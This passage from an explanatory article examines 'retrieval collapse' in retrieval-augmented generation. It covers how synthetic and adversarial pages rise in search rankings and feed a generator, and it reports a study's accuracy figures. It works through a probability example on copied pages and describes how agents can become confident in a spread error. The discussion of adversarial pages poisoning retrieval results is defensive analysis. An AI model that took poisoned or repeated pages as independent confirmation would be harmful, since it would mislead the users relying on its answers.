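Optimised pages took over the top ranks under both rankers, but the answers stayed about as accurate as before. Yu and colleagues call this the first stage of retrieval collapse. The generator still finds the answer because the new pages repeat what the originals contain, but its ten documents can come from fewer separate sources. This loss of diversity is a plausible inference, because the study measures the share of synthetic pages and doesn't count the separate sources.

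The second stage, in which harmful pages enter the results, was much milder in this test. The keyword ranker placed some adversarial pages in the top ten, but the generator almost never cited them, and more than a third of the adversarial pages still gave the right answer. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points, but this may be partly chance. Accuracy with the other ranker had fallen by 1.8 points earlier in the experiment, when its top ten contained almost no adversarial pages.

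A system's accuracy can stay stable while a risk grows unnoticed. Suppose one page wrongly places the Aster Institute in Southbridge, and automated sites turn it into six articles. The agent's first search finds one of these articles, and a second search finds three more. The agent has now read four pages that agree because they all repeat the same mistake.

### When a second search adds independent evidence

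Agreement between two pages is weaker evidence when they may be copies, just as copying weakens a vote. Suppose that 70% of pages on a subject are right, and that when one page is wrong, an independent page makes the same mistake 5% of the time. If a second, independent page agrees with the first, the probability that the first is right rises from 70% to 97%. If there is an 80% chance that the two pages share an origin, agreement raises the probability only to 73%.

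A second search therefore helps most when the corpus contains the right, uncorrupted passage and the first search missed it but a better query can find it, as in the tests of PRO-Step and BrowseComp-Plus. The agent also has to open the page and finish the answer.

If the first search retrieves a false passage, the second has to find a source with a different origin. For the Aster Institute, that could be its founding charter or an official register, since another article about the institute may only repeat the first one. The wording of the query probably matters too, because searching for "Aster Institute Southbridge" favours pages containing the false answer, while "Where was the Aster Institute founded?" doesn't. Date-aware re-ranking can help choose between old and new guidance, but it can't detect whether two recent pages copied the same source.

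In a closed corpus, such as a company's internal files, searching again may not help, even with a well-worded query. If a clerk's wrong entry has spread to every document, each new search will return it, and an agent that treats repetition as confirmation will become more confident in the error. Correcting it would require a record from outside the corpus or a person who knows the answer.
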